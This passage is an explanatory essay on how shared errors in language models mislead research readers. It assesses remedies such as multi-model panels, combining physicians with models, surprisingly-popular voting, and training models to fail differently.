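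The supplier of a language model can also correct an error for all its users at once, which no journal can do. Suppose a model gives a faulty account of the blood-pressure trial to 1,000 new readers a week, and a faulty review article reaches 20 a week for ten years, about 10,400 in total. The model misleads fewer people than the article if the supplier fixes it within ten weeks, but it misleads 52,000 if nobody notices the error for a year.

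A shared model can lengthen this delay, because its users don't see the conflicting accounts that would make them suspicious. An update changes only future answers. It doesn't alert people who have already read the faulty account or correct the papers they have written, and later models may be trained on those papers. If an update introduces a new error, the error reaches everyone just as quickly.

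Jason Hu (2026), who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, doubts that corrections reach AI systems at all. In *When Errors Become Consensus*, Hu describes a "synthetic consensus", in which a claim seems credible mainly because many sources repeat it, not because anyone has tested it independently. This happens when people reuse the claim without checking the evidence, it appears in several kinds of source (such as papers, textbooks, databases and AI systems), and each reuse makes it look more legitimate.

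None of these conditions requires AI. The muscle-disease claim Greenberg studied gained authority through repetition long before chatbots, and Hu's main example of persistence is the retracted omega-3 trial, which human authors kept citing. Hu argues that AI makes the problem worse because restating a claim with a model takes almost no effort, and each restatement can lose some of the original uncertainty.

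Publishers already have ways to announce corrections, including a public database of retractions and Crossmark, a system that flags changes to a paper. Hu argues that publishers use these unevenly and that AI models remain largely outside them, so a retraction is often just "a flag on a PDF". Hu is involved in two initiatives to improve this, and does not measure how often corrections reach models. But the argument is consistent with the tests in which models failed to recognize most retracted papers, and with the fake bixonimania preprint that stayed online for 23 months.

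Citations of retracted papers should be among the easier errors to fix. A chatbot that searches the web could check every paper against a retraction database before citing it, which human authors evidently don't do reliably. Misreadings of sound papers are harder to fix because no such database lists them. A journal won't retract the blood-pressure trial just because reviews describe it too broadly, so someone has to compare the model's account with the trial report and tell the supplier about the error before an update can correct it.

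## What restores independence, and how well does it work?

Someone who checks a model's account of a trial against the trial report can catch an error because the report is a separate source. Another opinion helps only if its errors differ from those already in circulation, so remedies should be judged by how much they reduce the correlation between errors.

### Asking several models

The easiest remedy is to ask several models and take the most common answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tried this with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help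 because the models make the same mistakes.

The 98.4% and 87% figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Each question had four options, so 15 random guesses would include the right answer on 98.7% of questions. The 98.4% therefore doesn't show that the models collectively knew the answers. Manrique and colleagues give no chance rate for the 87%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models that picked wrong options at random would average 67%, and a model that failed alone would always score 100%.

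The result of the vote is better evidence of shared errors. The models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and if their errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so voting helps someone who doesn't know which model is best, though using the best model alone would be more accurate.

Averaging numerical answers has a similar limit. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models pulled marks toward the middle of the scale. On average, they marked the weakest work about 12 points higher than human markers did, and the best work about 12 points lower. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of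 assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their marks was no more accurate than using the best model at each university. Human markers often disagree too, so the models may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors.

Corsi and colleagues removed part of the shared bias by correcting the marks. Claude marked too low overall, and adding 3.9 points to all its marks cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. To calculate this correction, they needed a sample of work that people had already marked. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks improved none of them and made Claude less accurate.

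### When agreement between models helps

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) got better results from agreement. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote twelve solutions to each problem. Liu then compared the model's own most common answer with the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies.

| Test | One model's most common answer | Panel's choice | All four models gave the same wrong answer |
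|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The largest gain is from 11 to 17 correct answers on a test of only 30 problems. The gain on GPQA could be due to chance. The panel's GPQA score was also not far above the 25% expected from guessing and well below what such models usually score, so this result needs to be replicated.

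The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula for the effective number of readers, four answers from one model are worth about 1.3 independent answers, and four from different families about 1.7. Asking the same model again therefore adds less independent information than asking a different model. Similarly, randomized advice was less effective than personalized advice in simulations of closely linked research problems.

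An increase from 1.3 to 1.7 seems too small to explain the gain on AIME. But models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer, and a vote can survive that. In the simplest version of Liu's formula, a panel of M models all give the same wrong answer with probability:

(chance that all M are wrong) × sᴹ

Here s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47. Under Liu's assumptions, all four are wrong on 6.4% of questions, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. They all give the same wrong answer on about 0.05% of questions if s is 0.3, and on 4.2% if s is 0.9.

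Mistakes tend to scatter on a mathematics problem because it can have countless wrong answers. A multiple-choice question about Colombian law has only three wrong answers, and one may be much more tempting than the others. A summary of the blood-pressure trial could go wrong in many ways, but the most tempting mistake is to leave out the kidney disease and write "patients with hypertension". For overgeneralization, a panel of models is therefore likely to behave more like the panel on Colombian law than the one on AIME.

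The two studies also used different comparisons. Liu compared a panel against repeated answers from one model, while Manrique and colleagues compared a panel against the best of 15 models, whose accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the models are very unequal. Including only the strongest models would fix that, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also share more of their errors.

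A panel can be more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for choosing answers. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 70% of the time, so users need to know how reliable agreement is for their kind of question. A full panel requires four answers per problem, but Liu reduced this by asking two models first and the others only if those two disagreed. This method used an average of 2.2 answers per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024, without lowering accuracy.

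A more elaborate method uses past results to set each model's weight. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to forecast yes-or-no events. On 94 questions settled after the models' training, the plain average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.313. Weights learned from 160 earlier questions reduced this to 0.241. This is a large improvement, but it is only slightly better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25.

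Models whose errors differed from those of the other models tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), and the weights were almost unrelated to accuracy. With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance. The method also needs questions with known answers. To use it for summaries of research, someone would first have to check a few hundred summaries against the papers.

Models on a panel should answer before they see one another's answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses how a model weighs an answer from another source. If a model is more willing to adopt answers it already finds plausible, it will adopt errors like its own at least as often as random ones. Letting models discuss a paper before they answer could therefore turn a shared leaning into a unanimous mistake.

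### Invented references

Agreement works well for spotting invented references, because a model can make up an article in so many ways that invented ones rarely match. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* audited ten models and found that few of the titles given by only one model were real, compared with 87.4% of those given by two and nearly all of those given by three or more. Asking one model three times worked nearly as well. Of the titles that appeared at least twice, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once.

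This filter also discards real references. Most pairs of models shared only 15% to 25% of their combined titles, so an obscure but relevant paper might come from just one model. The surviving papers are likely to be famous ones, which models already tend to suggest. The tests used smaller models without web search, so the percentages may not apply to current research tools.

Looking up a reference is usually better than asking more models about it. The audit's software searched three publication databases and took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference, probably less time than asking two more models. The search also checks the reference against a record outside the models, much as a formal proof checker tests a proof independently of them. However, 8 of the 75 references it classed as invented turned out to exist. Neither searching databases nor asking more models can show whether a real paper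 supports the claim it is cited for.

### Combining people with models

Combining a model with people may work better than combining it with other models, if people make different mistakes. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this with 2,133 written medical cases for which physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses on an online platform. The researchers gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

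They then combined the lists. Each diagnosis received points based on its rank and its source's past accuracy. A second-place diagnosis received half as many points as a first-place one from the same source. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared the same weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

The five models together outscored 85% of the physicians, yet adding a single physician to any one model still improved on that model alone. Adding a model also helped groups of physicians, and replacing one physician with either of the two best models made a group more accurate without changing its size.

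The gains came from physicians and models missing different diagnoses. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician listed it. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The best model missed 34% of diagnoses and the average physician missed 49%, but only about 24% were missed by both. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been 17%, so some cases were hard for both. The combined list could also have up to ten diagnoses instead of five, and a doctor would still have to choose among them.

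The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and physicians would probably add less to newer ones. Zöller and colleagues caution that the platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases, so the improvement in ordinary practice could be smaller. Two of the authors co-founded the company that runs the platform.

#### Why the order matters

The physicians in this study had not seen the models' answers. The best model missed 34 diagnoses per 100 cases, and a physician supplied about ten of them. If the physicians had read the model's list first and, in half of those ten cases, accepted it instead of thinking of the missing diagnosis, the pair would have missed 29 diagnoses instead of 24. If they had always accepted the model's list, the pair would have missed 34, the same as the model alone.

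Zöller and colleagues did not test this, though they say future trials should examine people's tendency to defer to automated advice. Some of the benefit may remain, because a good physician might notice what a model's list is missing. But a physician who sees the list before writing down their own diagnosis may never think of an alternative, and would then have no disagreement to resolve.

To save time, they also suggest asking another expert only when the first physician and the models disagree or the physician is unsure. A journal could do something similar with referees. This approach depends even more on the order, because agreement is reassuring only if the first person made up their mind alone.

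### Using what people expect others to say

Some statistical methods try to correct for shared information after people have answered. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents the best-known method. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

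One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people think so, but the capital is Harrisburg. As PsyPost explains, people who knew this expected most others to get it wrong. Almost everyone therefore predicted a high "yes" vote, and the actual vote was lower, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

To see why this can work, suppose 100 readers must say whether the blood-pressure trial covered hypertension in general. The abstract is misleading, so 65% would say "yes" even if all the patients had kidney disease. If the trial was general, 90% would say "yes". Readers know roughly how misleading abstracts can be but aren't sure which kind of trial this was, so they predict that between 65% and 90% will say "yes", with an average prediction of, say, 80%. If all the patients had kidney disease, 65 readers say "yes", which is fewer than predicted,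 so the rule correctly chooses "no". If the trial was general, 90 say "yes", which is more than predicted, so the rule correctly chooses "yes".

In tests, the rule made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, according to MIT. It requires asking each person one extra question. But it works only if some people have the right information and enough of them realize that others don't. If all 100 readers had used the same mistaken summary, they would all vote "yes" and expect everyone else to do the same, so the rule would return the shared error.

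Applying the idea to models has had mixed results. Corsi and colleagues tried a variant on their three models' marks, and it did worse than a plain average at all three universities. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) introduces an inverse form of the rule, along with other methods that use what one model's answer reveals about the others'. These methods consistently beat majority voting in its tests. Manrique and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic in writing that no such rule could recover the right answers, since they tried only majority voting.

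For numerical estimates, Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed a related correction in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). They ask people for their own estimate and for their prediction of the average estimate. The simplest version of the correction is:

corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

Suppose every reader has seen a summary suggesting that the drug helps 70% of patients. Each has also read part of the trial report, and the estimates they draw from it average 40%, the true figure. If they weigh the two sources equally, their final estimates average 55%. When they predict that average, they know everyone saw the 70% but can only guess what others took from the report, so their predictions average 62.5%. This is 7.5 points too high, so the correction lowers the average estimate by 7.5 points, to 47.5%, which halves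 its error.

Palley and Soll found in experiments that this correction can significantly outperform the plain average. It works because people's predictions lean even further toward the shared information than their estimates do. But if nobody has read the report, both the average estimate and the average prediction are 70%, and the correction does nothing. These methods can give more weight to independent reading, but only if some people have done it.

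### Training models to fail differently

Developers could instead try to make the models' errors less alike. Cohen and colleagues formalize this goal as producing several accurate models that seldom all fail on the same case. The simplest method is to train each model on a separate sample. If one model fails on a case with probability q, k models trained on independent samples all fail with probability qᵏ. At q = 5%, the probability that three models all fail is 1 in 8,000.

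Training three models on separate datasets of the same size takes three times as much data as training one. Splitting one dataset among the models needs less data but usually makes each model less accurate. Cohen and colleagues point to a theoretical result that two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can still be less likely to fail together than two copies of one model trained on all of it.

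They also study what happens when several models share all their data and differ only in the random choices made during training. Retraining is sure to help if the method is "replicable", which means that the same random choices nearly always lead to the same answer even when the data sample changes. This sounds like the opposite of diversity. But it means that a failure depends mainly on the random choices, which the developer can change, instead of on the sample. If ρ is the chance that two samples lead to different answers (not to be confused with error correlation), the chance that k models all fail is at most:

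(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples if q is below one half. For example, if q is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of samples, three models would fail together at most 0.8% of the time. But making a method that replicable could take thousands of times as much data, so Cohen and colleagues consider separate samples more practical.

No training method can supply information that the shared data lack. In the earlier example of a kind of case that occurs once in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer would need a sample of about 4,600 to cut that chance to 1%.

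These results concern models that sort cases into two categories. Cohen and colleagues leave models that generate text to future research, so their work offers no ready-made fix for summaries. Commercial developers also have little reason to train a less accurate model just because it would complement a competitor's.

### Changing how people read

Even with current models, readers can form a view of a paper before they ask a model about it, and write that view down so that they notice if the model changes it. The diagnosis study supports this indirectly, because its physicians answered alone, but it did not compare them with physicians who had seen a model's answer first.

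Not everyone would have to read the paper themselves. In the earlier comparison, where 80% of people copied one model and the rest read the paper, the effective number of readers could not exceed about 1.6. If 50% copied the model, the limit would be 4, and at 20% it would be 25. Reading the paper takes time, however, which is often what people hoped to save. A sensible compromise would be to reserve independent reading for papers that a decision depends on, and to expect it of referees and people who write reviews.

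Checking a key claim against the source takes less time. A reader who wants to know whom the blood-pressure trial covers can go straight to the section on participants. If each reader who does this has an even chance of spotting the kidney disease, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five will. At ten minutes each, that is less than an hour's work in total. But other readers benefit only if someone who finds the mistake publishes it. Even among authors, only about one in nine had acted on an inaccurate citation of their own work.

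Checking a model's claims uses up some of the time the model saves, and many of the scientists OpenAI surveyed already saw this as a limit on ChatGPT's value. A model that quotes the passage behind each claim could make checking faster, but the reader should still read the surrounding text, because an accurate quotation can leave out caveats in the next sentence.

Authors can record which model they used, its version and the date in less than a minute. This helps readers judge how independent the errors in different papers are, though it doesn't make them more independent. If nine reviews describe the drug as working in everyone and all nine relied on the same model's summary, a reader can treat them as little more than one opinion. Like a batch number on a medicine, the record would also let anyone who finds a fault in a model look for the papers it may have affected. Both uses depend on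 authors being honest about what they used, and a rule that made AI use look shameful would probably lead some to hide it.

Sending retractions to model developers also reduces shared error without making readers independent. A chatbot that searches the web could check a retraction database at little cost per question, but for a model without web search, the developer would have to change the model or add a separate check. The developer can measure the effect in either case by running Thelwall's test of retracted papers before and after the change. The test should still include sound papers, because otherwise a model that labeled every paper retracted would get a perfect score.
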